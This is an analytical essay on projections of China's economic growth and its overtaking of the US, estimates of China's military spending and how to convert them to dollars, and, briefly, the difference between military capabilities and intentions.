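In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, the Harvard economists Pritchett and Summers (2014) began with growth data from many countries rather than the details of China's economy. They found that a country's growth in one decade is a poor predictor of its growth in the next, explaining no more than 13 percent of the differences across as many as 142 countries. Output per person grew about 2 percent a year on average, and a country growing faster than that typically kept only about three-tenths of its lead into the next decade.

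Their twenty-year regression predicted that China's GDP per person would grow 3.9 percent a year from 2013 to 2033, with a standard error of 1.6 points. A forecast of 7 percent, which many people then considered cautious, was about two standard errors higher.

Very fast growth also tends to end abruptly. Pritchett and Summers list 28 episodes in which output per person grew more than 6 percent a year. The median episode lasted nine years, and median growth in the period that followed was 2.1 percent. China's episode had lasted 33 years by 2010, the longest in the data. Brazil's output per person grew 5.2 percent a year from 1967 to 1980, then hardly at all for 22 years.

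One objection is that this method ignores everything known about China itself, which had been beating the averages for three decades. Pritchett and Summers tested some versions of this objection. China's size doesn't seem to be a reason to expect its fast growth to last, since large countries' growth was, if anything, less persistent. But booms were more persistent than slumps, and using the figure for booms would raise the forecast for China's next decade to about 5 percent.

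More than ten years on, the forecast looks accurate. Its ten-year regression predicted that China would grow 5.0 percent a year per person up to 2023. Official growth averaged 5.8 percent a year from 2013 to 2022 (Rogoff and Yang 2023, *Rethinking China's Growth*), or a little over 5 percent per person. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, had forecast 6.6 percent per person through 2030. China slowed about as much as the cross-country record suggested, but the official figures show no sudden stop.

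By the same rule, if China is now growing 5 percent a year, 3 points above the world average, it should keep about 0.9 points of that lead and grow 2.9 percent a year over the next decade. Starting from Rhodium Group's figure of 2.75 percent gives 2.2 percent. Both results fall inside Rajah and Leng's range, although their method has almost nothing in common with this one. The standard error is still large, so growth of 4 percent would not be very surprising.

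### Has China peaked?

"Peak China" is the claim that China's power relative to its rivals is at or near its high point. The American political scientists Brands and Beckley popularized it in *China Is a Declining Power—and That's the Problem* (2021), mostly as a warning about war. The economic half of the argument rests on several premises, some much better than others.

Ageing is the most certain drag on China's growth. Beckley writes in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* that China will lose 200 million workers and gain 200 million people over 65 in thirty years. This is consistent with the decline that Rajah and Leng use, which lowers growth by about half a percentage point a year. Beckley also writes that the population could halve within thirty years, but this is inconsistent with his other figures. Halving would mean 700 million fewer people. Since the changes he gives for workers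 and the elderly cancel out, the whole decline would have to be in the number of children, and China has fewer than 700 million children.

Chinese officials reply that better education can make up for having fewer workers, an argument that China Leadership Monitor traces to the state newspaper *Economic Daily*. This is reasonable, since the average worker's skills would have to improve by 0.9 percent a year to offset the fall in numbers. But the argument leaves out the cost of pensions and care, which Beckley expects to rise from 10 to 30 percent of GDP by 2050. That money can't be invested, so ageing could slow growth by reducing investment as well as the number of workers.

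China's debt grew eightfold between 2010 and 2019, to more than three times GDP. In most countries this would point towards a banking crisis, but the Chinese state owns the four largest banks and can decide who takes the losses, so Brookings expects the government to contain the problem. The debt is more likely to slow growth gradually than to cause a crash. Banks that keep lending to failing borrowers have less to lend to better ones.

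The premise about political control is harder to judge. Beckley argues that Xi Jinping has starved private firms of capital to keep the party in charge, and Brookings reports that state-owned firms' share of bank lending rose from 36 percent in 2010 to 83 percent in 2016. But leaders can change course, as Xi did when he abandoned his "zero-COVID" policy. Pritchett and Summers found that autocracies have bigger booms and bigger busts than democracies, so political control is a reason for less confidence in any forecast, including a pessimistic one. A sudden political opening would also risk slowing growth. Of 22 countries that moved sharply towards democracy while growing faster than average, 21 grew more slowly in the following decade.

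Beckley's claim that foreign markets are closing to China has held up worst so far. Rich countries have put up many trade barriers, yet China's exports grew strongly in 2025. In *China's economic challenges*, a column for the news site Semafor, Browne (2026) notes that Chinese electric cars are making rapid inroads in Europe despite tariffs of up to 45 percent. Many of the Chinese analysts Browne spoke to fear that this success may provoke a stronger reaction.

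Beckley concludes that every country with debts, ageing or a fall in productivity like China's has gone through a decade or more of near-zero growth. China's growth has not fallen that low yet. Even Rhodium Group's figures put it at an average of more than 2 percent a year from 2023 to 2025.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "peak". Derek Scissors, the economist who doubts China's price data, co-wrote Foreign Affairs' *China Hasn't Reached the Peak of Its Power*. He also writes, in a forecast for 2026 and beyond excerpted by the John Locke Foundation, that in the long run growth "may persist, but barely". These views are compatible because a country can keep adding ships and missiles for many years while its economy slows.

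### Diminishing returns to building

Kenneth Rogoff of Harvard and Yuanchen Yang of the IMF make a narrower argument with better data. They count everything that goes into construction, including the steel, cement and services that builders buy. On this measure, property and infrastructure made up almost 32 percent of China's GDP in 2021. The American share has averaged 19 percent, and only Spain before its 2008 crash came close to China's.

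A high share needn't be a problem while a country is short of buildings, but China no longer is. Rogoff and Yang estimate that floor space per person rose from 36 square metres in 2010 to almost 49 in 2021, more than in France or Britain but less than America's 65. Almost four-fifths of the housing is in smaller and poorer cities, which people have recently been leaving.

Rogoff and Yang compared Chinese cities over two decades to test whether extra building still brings growth. Because growth also leads cities to build more, they used only the part of each city's building that they could predict from national swings in property investment and the city's earlier dependence on property. Building raised growth, but by less as the housing stock grew. They calculate that a typical city in 2020 should grow about 2.5 percentage points a year more slowly than a similar city in 2010, because it had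 over four times as much housing capital.

Rogoff and Yang first argued in 2020 that Chinese housing was near its peak, and they were right. Most experts at the time expected a gentle slowdown with little effect on overall growth, as the two recall in *China's Real Estate Challenge* (2024). Property investment was still falling steeply in 2026.

The housing glut is a poor reason to expect slow growth in the 2040s, even if it takes ten years to clear. If construction shrinks from about 30 percent of GDP to 20, something else has to replace a tenth of the economy. Spread over ten years, that would slow growth by about a percentage point a year, and then the drag would end. Ning Zhu, a finance professor in Shanghai who predicted the property collapse, tells Browne that the supply of new housing would cover about five years of demand and that prices are down about 40 percent from their peak.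 He doesn't expect the market to reach bottom in 2026. The lasting effect on growth depends on whether the money that used to go into flats is put to better use.

### Room to catch up

Optimists argue that China has room to grow because it is still relatively poor. Its GDP per person was $13,445 in 2024, so it can still copy technology that richer countries have already invented. Martin Wolf cites Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which have become more than twice as rich since they passed China's present income. Brookings adds that China's poorer provinces can also copy its best ones, which already use the world's most advanced methods.

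China's best-known optimist is Justin Yifu Lin, a former chief economist of the World Bank who teaches at Peking University. In *The logic of China's rise*, Lin (2025) calls this room for copying the "latecomer's advantage". He says that 13 economies since the Second World War have used it to grow 7 percent a year or more for at least 25 years. In response to the worry about political control, he argues that a large state sector needn't prevent fast growth, because during its best decades China kept protecting its state-owned firms while letting private and foreign ones into new industries.

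Being behind is not enough. Most poor countries have had even more to copy than China, but only 13 economies have sustained fast growth. Growth later slowed sharply even in the East Asian economies that are among the greatest successes on record. In Pritchett and Summers' data, growth per person fell from 9.0 to 3.4 percent in Japan after 1970, from 8.4 to 4.4 in South Korea after 1991 and from 6.8 to 3.5 in Taiwan after 1994. If China's growth per person settled at about 3.5 to 4.5 percent, it would be following the best available precedents.

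China also differs from them, mostly in ways that make fast growth harder. It is too large to keep raising its share of world exports as they did, and the United States is trying to keep some technologies out of its reach. I think the catch-up argument supports the top half of Rajah and Leng's range, but only enough to make 4 percent growth believable, not likely.

### New industries and AI

Lin expects China to lead some new industries as well as catch up in old ones. By 2020 it already led the world in electric vehicles, though it had never caught up with Germany in petrol engines. But high technology is still too small, by Rhodium Group's figures, to replace property and infrastructure as drivers of growth.

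AI could change that by raising productivity across the whole economy. It could also soften the effect of ageing, if machines do work that a shrinking workforce can't. An extra percentage point of productivity growth a year would leave China's economy about 28 percent larger after 25 years than it would otherwise be. Rajah and Leng's range leaves out such surprises, so it is a projection for a world in which AI changes fairly little.

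Yanmei Xie of the Mercator Institute for China Studies warns that China's plan to spread AI through its factories would add to deflation in an economy that already has trouble selling what it makes. Technology that raises output pushes prices down, she tells Browne, and in China every industry the state favours ends up with too many producers and a price war. This objection is serious for the next few years but weaker over decades, because a government can choose to address weak demand, whereas it cannot simply order higher productivity.

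Chinese opinion is probably gloomier than it looks from outside, because optimists like Lin can speak publicly more easily than pessimists. Browne found that economists and analysts agreed the outlook for 2026 was bleak, but the vast majority refused to speak on the record.

### What a point of growth is worth by 2050

Small differences in growth rates lead to very large differences in the size of economies over a generation. Brookings starts from 2022, when the American economy was worth $25.5 trillion and China's $17.9 trillion. It assumes that America grows 2 percent a year and that relative prices and exchange rates don't change. The American economy would then reach $44.4 trillion by 2050, 1.74 times its 2022 size.

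| China's growth, 2022 to 2050 | China's GDP in 2050 | Compared with America's |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $31.2 trillion | 30% smaller |
| 3% | $41.0 trillion | 8% smaller |
| 3.3% | about $44 trillion | level |
| 5% | $70.2 trillion | 58% larger |

Rajah and Leng's most likely range is therefore just below the growth rate at which China's economy would catch up with that of the US. Only the gap between the two countries' growth rates matters for this comparison, so if AI added a percentage point to both, each country would be far richer in 2050 but their relative size would barely change.

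### Why the date of overtaking keeps moving

Since 2022 China's GDP has fallen relative to America's when measured in dollars, for reasons that have little to do with how much China produces. Both countries' GDP in dollars depends on real growth and inflation, but China's also depends on the exchange rate.

According to official figures, China's real output grew 16 percent between 2022 and 2025, about twice as much as America's. But in dollars, China's economy fell from 70 percent of the size of America's to about 65 percent, because American prices rose by more than a tenth while Chinese prices barely moved, and the yuan lost value against the dollar. Real growth alone would have raised the ratio to about 75 percent.

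Nicholas Lardy of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, had made this point by 2024. Xu (2024) reports in China Daily that Lardy called it a misconception that China had stopped catching up, and expected it to grow at twice the American rate. According to Pearls and Irritations' *End of peak China?* (2024), his case depends on relative inflation, interest rates and exchange rates. High American interest rates draw money into dollars and push the yuan down. This can reverse, but it can take a long time.

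Rajah and Leng's projection was about right on China's growth but badly wrong on how its economy would compare with America's in dollars. The data behind their Lowy Institute paper, *Revising down the rise of China*, showed China's economy reaching 85 percent of America's in 2025 and overtaking it around 2030, with a lead that stays under 20 percent. The actual figure for 2025 was 20 points lower, although official growth had held up well.

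The next table gives the approximate year when China would overtake America at different growth rates, again assuming that America grows 2 percent a year and that relative prices and exchange rates don't change further. The columns differ only in their starting point.

| China's growth | Starting from 2022 | Starting from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2034 | 2040 |
| 4% | 2040 | 2048 |
| 3% | 2058 | 2070 |

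Price and currency movements over three years delayed China's projected catch-up by 6 to 12 years and raised the growth rate it needs to catch up by 2050 from 3.3 percent to 3.8 percent. A 20 percent rise in the yuan would lower the required rate to about 3 percent.

Published expectations have moved in the same direction. In 2010 the economic historian Robert Fogel predicted a Chinese economy of $123 trillion by 2040. By 2022 Rajah and Leng expected China to hold a narrow lead over the United States from about 2030. Brookings notes that by the autumn of 2023 a wave of publications was predicting that China would never overtake. In 2025 Lin still expected China to match and perhaps pass the United States, probably by the middle of the century. In an interview with Tang that year, *Why US economist Nicholas Lardy thinks the 'peak China' theory has peaked*, Lardy also thought convergence was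 possible. Scissors, forecasting for 2026 and beyond, expects that China won't be a truly rich country in 10, 20 or 30 years.

Growth forecasts have moved much less than these dates. In April 2022 the IMF expected China to grow 4.9 percent in 2026 and 4.5 percent in 2027. By 2026 it had lowered both figures by only about 0.4 points. China overtook the United States years ago at purchasing power parity. Predictions of when it will become the largest economy at market exchange rates depend mostly on assumptions about the dollar.

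### What divides the projections

Nearly everyone expects China's workforce to shrink, its returns on construction to fall and its growth to slow. Even Lin, who expects the latecomer's advantage to last, doesn't claim the old pace will return. According to Brookings, the projections differ because they make different assumptions about policy in the distant future, above all about how much freedom the party will give private firms.

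That decision could move growth from the bottom of the 2 to 5 percent range to at least the middle, so future choices account for at least 1.5 of the 3 points. Doubts about today's data account for roughly 0.7 points, based on how much of a difference in current growth usually lasts into the next decade. Most of the rest comes from disagreement between models, chiefly over whether China's growth will regress to the mean or China will keep catching up with richer countries. Differences in scope hardly matter. Currency conversion doesn't affect the growth rate itself, but since 2022 it has shifted the date when China's economy would pass America's in dollars more than any other factor.

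## How much China spends on its military

China's government announces its defence budget each March as a single figure with almost no detail. The budget for 2026 is 1.91 trillion yuan, which CSIS converts to $276.7 billion. Most experts think China spends more than it announces. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, puts spending in 2025 at $341 billion, close to SIPRI's $335.5 billion. Both estimates are more than a third above that year's announced budget. The Pentagon wrote in 2025 that actual spending may be 32 to 63 percent above the official figure.

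Four other estimates are higher still because they also adjust for China's lower prices. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham, 2024) puts spending at $471 billion for 2024. Peter Robertson, an economist at the University of Western Australia, estimates $476 billion for 2021, according to *Reality Check*, from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint. Yerger, Hodgins and Ma (2024), of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a research centre that works for the US military, estimate about $500 billion for 2020 in *Estimating Foreign Military Investment*. The highest figure, $711 billion for 2022, comes from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), whose defence analyst Mackenzie Eaglen explains the calculation in *China's Hidden Military Spending*.

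To make these estimates, analysts first add spending that the official budget leaves out. Some then convert the total from yuan to dollars at purchasing power parity (PPP) rates, which raises the dollar value.

| Estimate | Year | Total, billion dollars | Added to the official budget | Then multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official budget | 2025 | about 247 | nothing | 1 |
| SIPRI | 2025 | 335.5 | 36% | 1 |
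| IISS | 2025 | 341 | 38% | 1 |
| Pentagon | 2025 | about 325 to 402 | 32 to 63% | 1 |
| Fravel and colleagues | 2024 | 471 | 43% | 1.4 |
| Robertson | 2021 | 476 | same as SIPRI | 1.6 |
| APL | 2020 | about 500 | 42% | 1.9 |
| AEI | 2022 | 711 | 71% | 2.4 (official budget only) |

Most estimates add around 40 percent to China's official military budget, so analysts roughly agree on how much spending the budget leaves out, but they agree much less about the multiplier.

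The estimates also differ by more than they appear to, because they cover different years. China's official budget grew 29 percent between 2020 and 2024. If APL's figure had grown at the same rate, it would have reached about $645 billion by 2024, far above the $471 billion that Fravel and colleagues estimate.

### What counts as military spending

The official budget leaves out the People's Armed Police, the coast guard, some payments to veterans, some military research and parts of the space programme. The armed police mainly deal with unrest at home, but they answer to the same commission as the PLA and would support it in a war. The coast guard has hundreds of ships, and some are former navy corvettes that still carry a 76-millimetre gun. The budget does cover a few things that many countries pay for from other budgets, such as disaster relief and offices for retired senior officers.

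Fravel and colleagues add 726 billion yuan to China's official military spending figure of 1.67 trillion yuan for 2024. The added spending includes 267 billion for payments to veterans and military families, 251 billion for research, 184 billion for the People's Armed Police, 19 billion for the coast guard and 5 billion for military construction.

Eaglen adds $162 billion for 2022, partly by counting more items. These include China's entire self-reported space budget of about $21 billion, civilian projects included, and arms imports, which Fravel and colleagues believe the official budget now covers. Eaglen puts the People's Armed Police at $45 billion. Fravel and colleagues put it at $25.5 billion at the market rate, assuming the force's published budget now includes the money it gets from local governments. CSIS reports a widespread belief that the central government's figure for the force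 is much too low, so Eaglen may be closer on this item.

Military research is the hardest item to estimate because China has never published a total for it. SIPRI takes all the government research spending China announces, subtracts what it can trace to specific programmes, and assumes most of the rest is military. Fravel and colleagues build their estimate from defence industries and national research programmes. The two methods give similar results, 14 and 15 percent of the official defence budget.

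Yerger and colleagues at APL estimated China's military spending on science and technology by adding up three sources. The first was central government agencies, which had 379 billion yuan for science and technology in 2021. Agencies that publish their budgets accounted for 248 billion of this. The other 131 billion went to agencies that don't, including the defence ministry, the state security ministry and the atomic energy authority. The researchers assumed that 90 percent of that 131 billion was military, which gives 118 billion. They added about 105 billion for universities and 40 billion for state defence companies, for a total of about 262 billion.

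The university figure is the weakest part of APL's total. An Australian think tank rates 105 Chinese universities by how risky they are for foreign partners, and Yerger and colleagues used these ratings to estimate the military share of each university's research spending, from 10 percent for low risk to 50 percent for very high risk. The 50 percent rests largely on one university, the Harbin Institute of Technology, which spent 52 percent of its research money on defence in 2018. The Pentagon accounts for 8.2 percent of research spending across American universities, but 56 percent at Georgia Tech. APL also left out more than a thousand Chinese research universities, which could make its figure too low. Halving the university figure would lower APL's total by only about 3 percent.

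No estimate fully covers spending under "military-civil fusion", China's policy of merging civilian and military research and industry. Robertson gave the example of dockyards in a talk recorded in the Australia-China Relations Institute's *Measuring China's military rise and implications for Australia* (2024). American officials see the size of China's navy but can't find the yards that support it in the budget. Robertson offered to include such spending if anyone could supply a number.

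### What to count on the American side

Comparing China's military spending with that of the United States requires deciding what to count for both countries. The Pentagon's budget for 2024 was $846 billion. Adding the Department of Veterans Affairs and the US Coast Guard brings the total to $1,229 billion, and adding the rest of the Department of Homeland Security brings it to $1,319 billion. China's $471 billion is 56 percent of the Pentagon's budget but 36 to 38 percent of the wider American totals.

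Counting the same kinds of off-budget spending for both countries hardly changes the ratio between them. At market exchange rates, China's official budget was 28 percent of the $825 billion that Congress approved for the Pentagon that year. With off-budget items included, China's total was 25 to 27 percent of America's. These items make up 30 percent of China's total and 31 to 36 percent of America's.

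Some comparisons add these items only for China. AEI compares its $711 billion estimate of Chinese spending with a Pentagon budget of $742 billion and concludes that China spends 96 percent as much, but its Chinese total includes coast guards, retirement payments and a space programme, which the Pentagon's budget mostly leaves out. Fravel and colleagues found a worse case in a 2020 study from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The study removed research from the American budget but used a Chinese figure that included it. They also criticise a 2023 bill in Congress that would have counted military-civil fusion for China but not for the United States.

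Their own comparison overstates American strength relative to China in a different way. It includes $369 billion for veterans' care and benefits, over a quarter of the wider American total, and most of that money does nothing for the forces that would fight today. Excluding veterans' spending for both countries raises China's share to between 41 and 46 percent.

### Turning yuan into dollars

If off-budget items made up 30 percent of China's military spending in 2024, the official 1.67 trillion yuan would be the other 70 percent, and the total would be 1.67 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.4 trillion yuan. At the market rate of 7.2 yuan to the dollar, that is about $331 billion. At 4.2 yuan, the World Bank's PPP rate for the whole economy in 2017, it is about $568 billion. At 3.4 yuan, close to what the IMF's latest figures imply, it is about $700 billion. The choice of rate can therefore more than double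 the dollar total.

Market exchange rates also distort changes over time. China's defence budget rose 7 percent in yuan in 2026, but about 13 percent in CSIS's dollar figures, from $244.8 billion to $276.7 billion. The difference arose because the yuan strengthened from about 7.3 to 6.9 per dollar. A stronger yuan makes imports cheaper but doesn't help the PLA pay Chinese soldiers or shipyards.

An economy-wide PPP rate has a different problem, because armed forces don't buy the same mix of things as the economy as a whole. Fravel and colleagues therefore use a separate rate for each kind of spending. Their June *Appendix* (2024) lists the rates, based on prices the World Bank collected in 2017. A second August *Appendix* (2024) uses prices from 2021.

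| Spending in 2024 | Billion yuan | Yuan per dollar, June | Billion dollars, June | Yuan per dollar, August | Billion dollars, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 494 | 3.38 | 147 | 3.30 | 150 |
| Operations and training | 554 | 5.14 | 108 | 5.03 | 110 |
| Equipment | 621 | 9.33 | 67 | 9.92 | 63 |
| Veterans and families | 267 | 3.38 | 79 | 3.30 | 81 |
| Additional research | 251 | 7.20 | 35 | 7.20 | 35 |
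| Armed police and coast guard | 203 | 5.95 | 34 | 6.08 | 33 |
| Construction | 5 | 2.31 | 2 | 1.93 | 3 |
| Total | 2,396 | 5.1 (average) | 471 | 5.1 (average) | 474 |

The personnel rate is the average of the rates for military pay (2.70) and for consumer goods such as food and clothing (4.05). The operations rate is the average of the market rate (used for fuel), the rate for the whole economy and the rate for consumer goods. The research rate is the market rate because China's best scientists earn close to international salaries.

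This averaging makes the total slightly too low. If half the yuan are converted at 2.70 to the dollar and half at 4.05, the effective rate is 3.24, not the simple average of 3.38. Correcting this throughout would add about $25 billion. Using price surveys from 2017 or 2021 for spending in 2024 probably also makes the total too low, because American prices have risen much faster than Chinese prices since then.

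### Can Chinese weapons cost more than American ones?

The table's rate for equipment implies that a yuan buys less equipment in China than its market value in dollars would buy in the United States. In the World Bank's 2017 survey, machinery and equipment that cost a dollar in the United States cost 9.3 yuan in China, when a dollar traded for 6.8 yuan. In the 2021 survey, the figure was 9.9 yuan, when a dollar traded for 6.45. All four surveys since 2005 show the same disadvantage.

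Fravel and colleagues explain that although China is the world's largest manufacturer, many of its factories depend on foreign machine tools, robots and components. The cost of these includes tariffs, delivery, installation and learning to use them, and sanctions can raise it further. When China develops its own versions instead, it has to pay for the research and the failed attempts, and it may spread those costs over only a few units.

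But the World Bank's category covers machine tools, computers, engines, industrial software and vehicles, and China's navy doesn't buy its destroyers on the market for those products. Fravel and colleagues accept that the market rate would be a reasonable alternative, which would raise their total from $471 billion to about $491 billion.

APL's evidence points the other way. Yerger and colleagues found prices for four Chinese weapons and compared them with similar American ones:

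- Type 052D destroyer: 4.5 billion yuan against $2.1 billion, or 2.15 yuan per dollar
- Type 055 cruiser: 7 billion yuan against $1.79 billion, or 3.91
- Y-9 transport plane: 350 million yuan against $91.3 million, or 3.83
- HQ-9 air defence battery: 2.48 billion yuan against $967 million, or 2.56

The average is 3.1 yuan per dollar, about a third of the World Bank's rate for equipment. At that rate, China's 2024 equipment budget would be worth about $200 billion instead of $67 billion, and Fravel and colleagues' total would exceed $600 billion.

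The comparison covers only four weapons and assumes that the two weapons in each pair are equally good. Yerger and colleagues compare both Chinese warships with the same American class of destroyer, even though one Chinese ship costs over 50 percent more than the other. The true rate for equipment probably lies somewhere between 3.1 and 9.9, and China doesn't publish the prices that would settle it. The wide range matters because equipment makes up more than a third of the official budget.

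### What a Chinese soldier is worth in dollars

The argument for a PPP rate is strongest for personnel. Robertson pointed out in a talk recorded by the Australia-China Relations Institute that China's personnel budget looks about a third the size of America's at market rates. Yet China has 2.7 million active personnel, nearly twice as many as the United States. A truck driver earns 55,000 yuan (about $8,000) a year in China, compared with $40,000 in America, and soldiers' pay shows a similar pattern.

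Robertson (2019), in *International Comparisons of Real Military Purchasing Power*, estimated that 1.2 yuan buys as much military labour in China as a dollar does in the United States. The rate is based on the share of each country's GDP that goes to workers, adjusted for schooling, rather than on soldiers' actual pay, which is hard to collect for the 59 countries in the study.

Fravel and colleagues looked up actual pay. A junior sergeant earns about $2,730 a month in the US Army, and a PLA soldier of equivalent rank earns about 7,300 yuan. That works out to 2.7 yuan to the dollar, more than twice Robertson's rate of 1.2. If the rate applies directly to the budget, the PLA's 494 billion yuan for personnel is worth $183 billion at 2.7 and $412 billion at 1.2.

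Evidence from a single rank is also weak. Yerger and colleagues used a rate of 1.87, calculated in much the same way as Robertson's, and checked it against published pay for ten ranks. The average rate across those ranks was 2.16. It ranged from 2.3 to 2.6 for enlisted soldiers but was only 1.25 for colonels, who earn far less in China than in America. Most soldiers are enlisted, so the right figure is probably around 2.4, and Robertson's original rate looks much too low.

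The 2019 paper valued China's 2017 military spending at 2.1 times the market-rate figure. Robertson (2023), in *The Military Rise of China*, revises the method and lowers this to 1.6 times. Fravel and colleagues complain that the revision has had much less attention than the original.

More basically, they object that PPP rates are meant for comparing the same goods, and a Chinese conscript who serves for two years isn't the same as an American volunteer who may serve for ten. *China's Defense Spending* (2024), their reply to the $700 billion estimates, adds that PPP adjustments raise the value of the least lethal forces, such as light infantry, the most. That is a good reason not to treat a PPP total as a measure of fighting power, but a weaker reason to use market rates, which value nearly three Chinese sergeants the same as one American sergeant.

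### Why there is no single right rate

Even perfect price data wouldn't produce one correct comparison of Chinese and American military spending, because the result depends on which country's prices are used. Imagine that China has 2 million soldiers and 100 warships, and America has 1 million soldiers and 300 warships. At American prices of, say, $100,000 a soldier and $1 billion a ship, China's forces cost $300 billion and America's cost $400 billion, so China's cost 75 percent as much. At Chinese prices of, say, 200,000 yuan a soldier and 5 billion yuan a ship, China's forces cost 900 billion yuan and America's cost 1.7 trillion, so China's cost 53 percent as much.

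Each country looks bigger at the other's prices, because it buys more of what is cheap at home. China wouldn't employ so many soldiers if it had to pay them American wages. (The CIA had the same problem when it priced Soviet forces in dollars.)

Robertson and APL deal with this by using a Törnqvist index, which combines the rates for personnel, operations and equipment into one:

overall rate = (personnel rate)^a × (operations rate)^b × (equipment rate)^c

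Here a, b and c are the shares of military spending that go to each category, averaged between China and the United States so that the result doesn't depend on only one country's spending mix. APL uses rates of 1.87 yuan to the dollar for personnel, 4.18 for operations and 4.78 for equipment, with shares of about 23, 35 and 42 percent. The combined rate is 3.67 yuan to the dollar, which converts a 2020 budget of 1.83 trillion yuan to about $500 billion. Converting each category separately and adding up the dollars would have given about $545 billion.

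In APL's estimate, Yerger and colleagues applied the economy-wide PPP rate to the 78 percent of equipment spending that they think China doesn't trade internationally, including all research, and the market rate to the rest. They had no Chinese breakdown, so they based the split partly on American procurement. Robertson's 2019 paper used the market rate for all equipment. Fravel and colleagues, Robertson and APL each treat equipment differently, which explains much of the difference between APL's multiplier of 1.9 and Fravel and colleagues' 1.4.

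### The $700 billion dispute

In 2023 Senator Dan Sullivan said that China's defence spending was probably close to $700 billion, a figure that reportedly came from American intelligence. Nobody has published the calculation behind it. In 2021 General Mark Milley, then America's top military officer, told Congress that Chinese and Russian budgets together exceeded America's "if all the cards are put on the table".

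AEI's study is the most detailed public case for a figure this high. It starts from the official budget for 2022, $229 billion, and splits it in the proportions China last reported to the UN, for 2020: $68 billion for personnel, $76 billion for operations and $85 billion for equipment. A PPP adjustment raises operations to $121 billion and equipment to $135 billion. An adjustment for labour costs raises personnel to $293 billion, more than four times the original. The three categories then add up to $549 billion, and the $162 billion of off-budget items brings the total to $711 billion.

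Eaglen argues that even this estimate may be too low, because it leaves out China's maritime militia, its state-sponsored hackers and much of its investment in technologies with both civilian and military uses. Eaglen cites the intelligence figure as support. The two figures roughly agree, but the method behind the intelligence figure is unpublished, so readers cannot tell whether it is independent evidence or relies on the same assumptions.

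AEI's total is $240 billion higher than that of Fravel and colleagues. About $146 billion of the difference comes from personnel, $68 billion from equipment, $13 billion from operations and only $12 billion from off-budget items. Most of the dispute is therefore about how to value Chinese personnel in dollars, and hidden spending accounts for much less of it than the title of Eaglen's article suggests.

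AEI's figure for personnel looks too high. APL puts American spending on military personnel at about $158 billion in 2020. AEI's $293 billion for China is nearly twice that, for a Chinese force nearly twice as large as the American one, so it values the average Chinese soldier about as highly as the average American soldier. If Chinese soldiers are less well trained, the figure should be lower.

The Quincy Institute's *New Estimate Of Chinese Military Spending Doesn’t Hold Water* calls AEI's total a fantasy and says that China spends about half as much as the United States even in the worst case. Half is a little too low, because the institute's own upper figure, Robertson's $476 billion, is 59 percent of American spending in the same year.

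Congress has ordered the Pentagon to publish a study comparing Chinese and American military spending, and the Heritage Foundation's *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget* also calls on the government to release its estimates. The Pentagon's 2025 range offers little support for the $700 billion figure, since even its upper end is only about $400 billion. However, the percentages in that range seem to account for items missing from China's budget, not for China's lower prices.

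An estimate of about $450 billion to $600 billion seems reasonable for China's 2024 military spending at American prices. The lower end assumes China pays more than America for equipment, and the upper end assumes it pays far less, as APL's four weapons suggest. SIPRI's lower figure is still useful as part of a consistent series across countries and years.

### What a spending total can say about military strength

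A figure for total military spending is most useful for showing how heavy a burden the armed forces are on the economy. Calculating that burden doesn't require an exchange rate, because China's military spending and GDP are both in yuan. China's official 2025 budget was about 1.3 percent of GDP, or about 1.8 percent with off-budget items. American military spending has averaged about 3.8 percent of GDP since 2000. China could therefore spend much more if its leaders wanted to, even with a slower economy.

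Comparing total spending can hide differences in what the money buys. In Robertson's figures, China's total military spending is 59 percent of America's, but its equipment spending is only 37 percent of America's. The trend is more worrying for Washington, because since 2000 China's military spending has grown about threefold after inflation and its equipment spending nearly eightfold, while the number of soldiers has fallen.

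A shift in spending from soldiers to weapons can lower the PPP total, though few military planners would conclude that it had made China weaker. Fravel and colleagues split the budget in the proportions China reported for 2020, when equipment took 37 percent. China has since told the UN that equipment took 42.4 percent in 2024. Using that share lowers their total by about $12 billion because, at their conversion rates, a yuan buys less when spent on equipment.

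Yearly spending is also different from accumulated military strength. Fravel and colleagues argue that if China spent nearly $700 billion a year, it should have more modern aircraft, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers than it does. This check is useful but rough, because ships and aircraft last for decades and today's fleet reflects many years of much smaller budgets. China could be spending almost as much as the United States and still have far fewer ships and aircraft.

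America spreads its forces around the world, while China can concentrate on its own region, so Eaglen argues that each Chinese defence dollar goes further. Bates Gill, a specialist on China's military, made a similar point after Robertson's talk, saying that the danger China could pose in a war over Taiwan has little to do with its overall budget. On the other side, the Quincy Institute notes that much of China's military is for internal security and that the country last fought a war in 1979. APL adds that corruption and waste use up some of the money.

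American military spending is changing fast. According to CSIS, the United States is due to spend nearly $1.09 trillion on defence in fiscal year 2026, and the Trump administration has asked for $1.54 trillion for 2027, which Congress hasn't approved. The increase would be about $450 billion, more than SIPRI's estimate of China's entire military spending. In March 2024 Robertson guessed that China's military spending might match America's in about 15 years if past trends continued. China's spending would have to grow about 3.5 percentage points a year faster than America's, which looks much harder if Congress approves even part of the request.

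The estimates differ mostly because they convert yuan into dollars differently. Conversion accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between the official figure of $229 billion for 2022 and AEI's estimate of $711 billion. Scope, meaning which items are counted as military spending, accounts for the other third. Conversion explains even more of the differences among the outside estimates, since most of them add similar items to the official budget. Scope matters more in comparisons with the United States. Poor data make both problems worse, and uncertainty about weapon prices alone amounts to about $130 billion. Disagreements about how China will change and what its leaders will choose explain none of the spread, because the estimates cover money China has already spent.

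## What China's armed forces can do and what its leaders intend

A capability is something a country's armed forces could do if its leaders ordered it. An intention is what those leaders plan to do, or would choose to do in a given situation. Analysts can learn little about either from spending totals, so they also study weapons, exercises, speeches and appointments.

China's military capabilities are easier to observe than its leaders' intentions. A missile silo takes months to build and shows up in satellite photographs, whereas a decision to go to war may exist only in the minds of a few people, who can change it overnight. Analysts are therefore tempted to infer the leaders' intentions from what China builds.

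Leaders' intentions are hard to infer from their weapons because one weapon can serve several purposes. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China has built some 320 silos for intercontinental missiles in three desert fields since 2020. A government would build silos like these if it wanted to match the American arsenal and coerce its neighbours, but also if it feared that an American first strike could wipe out its small nuclear force. The silos are evidence for one of these motives only to the extent that a government with the other motive would have been less likely to build them.

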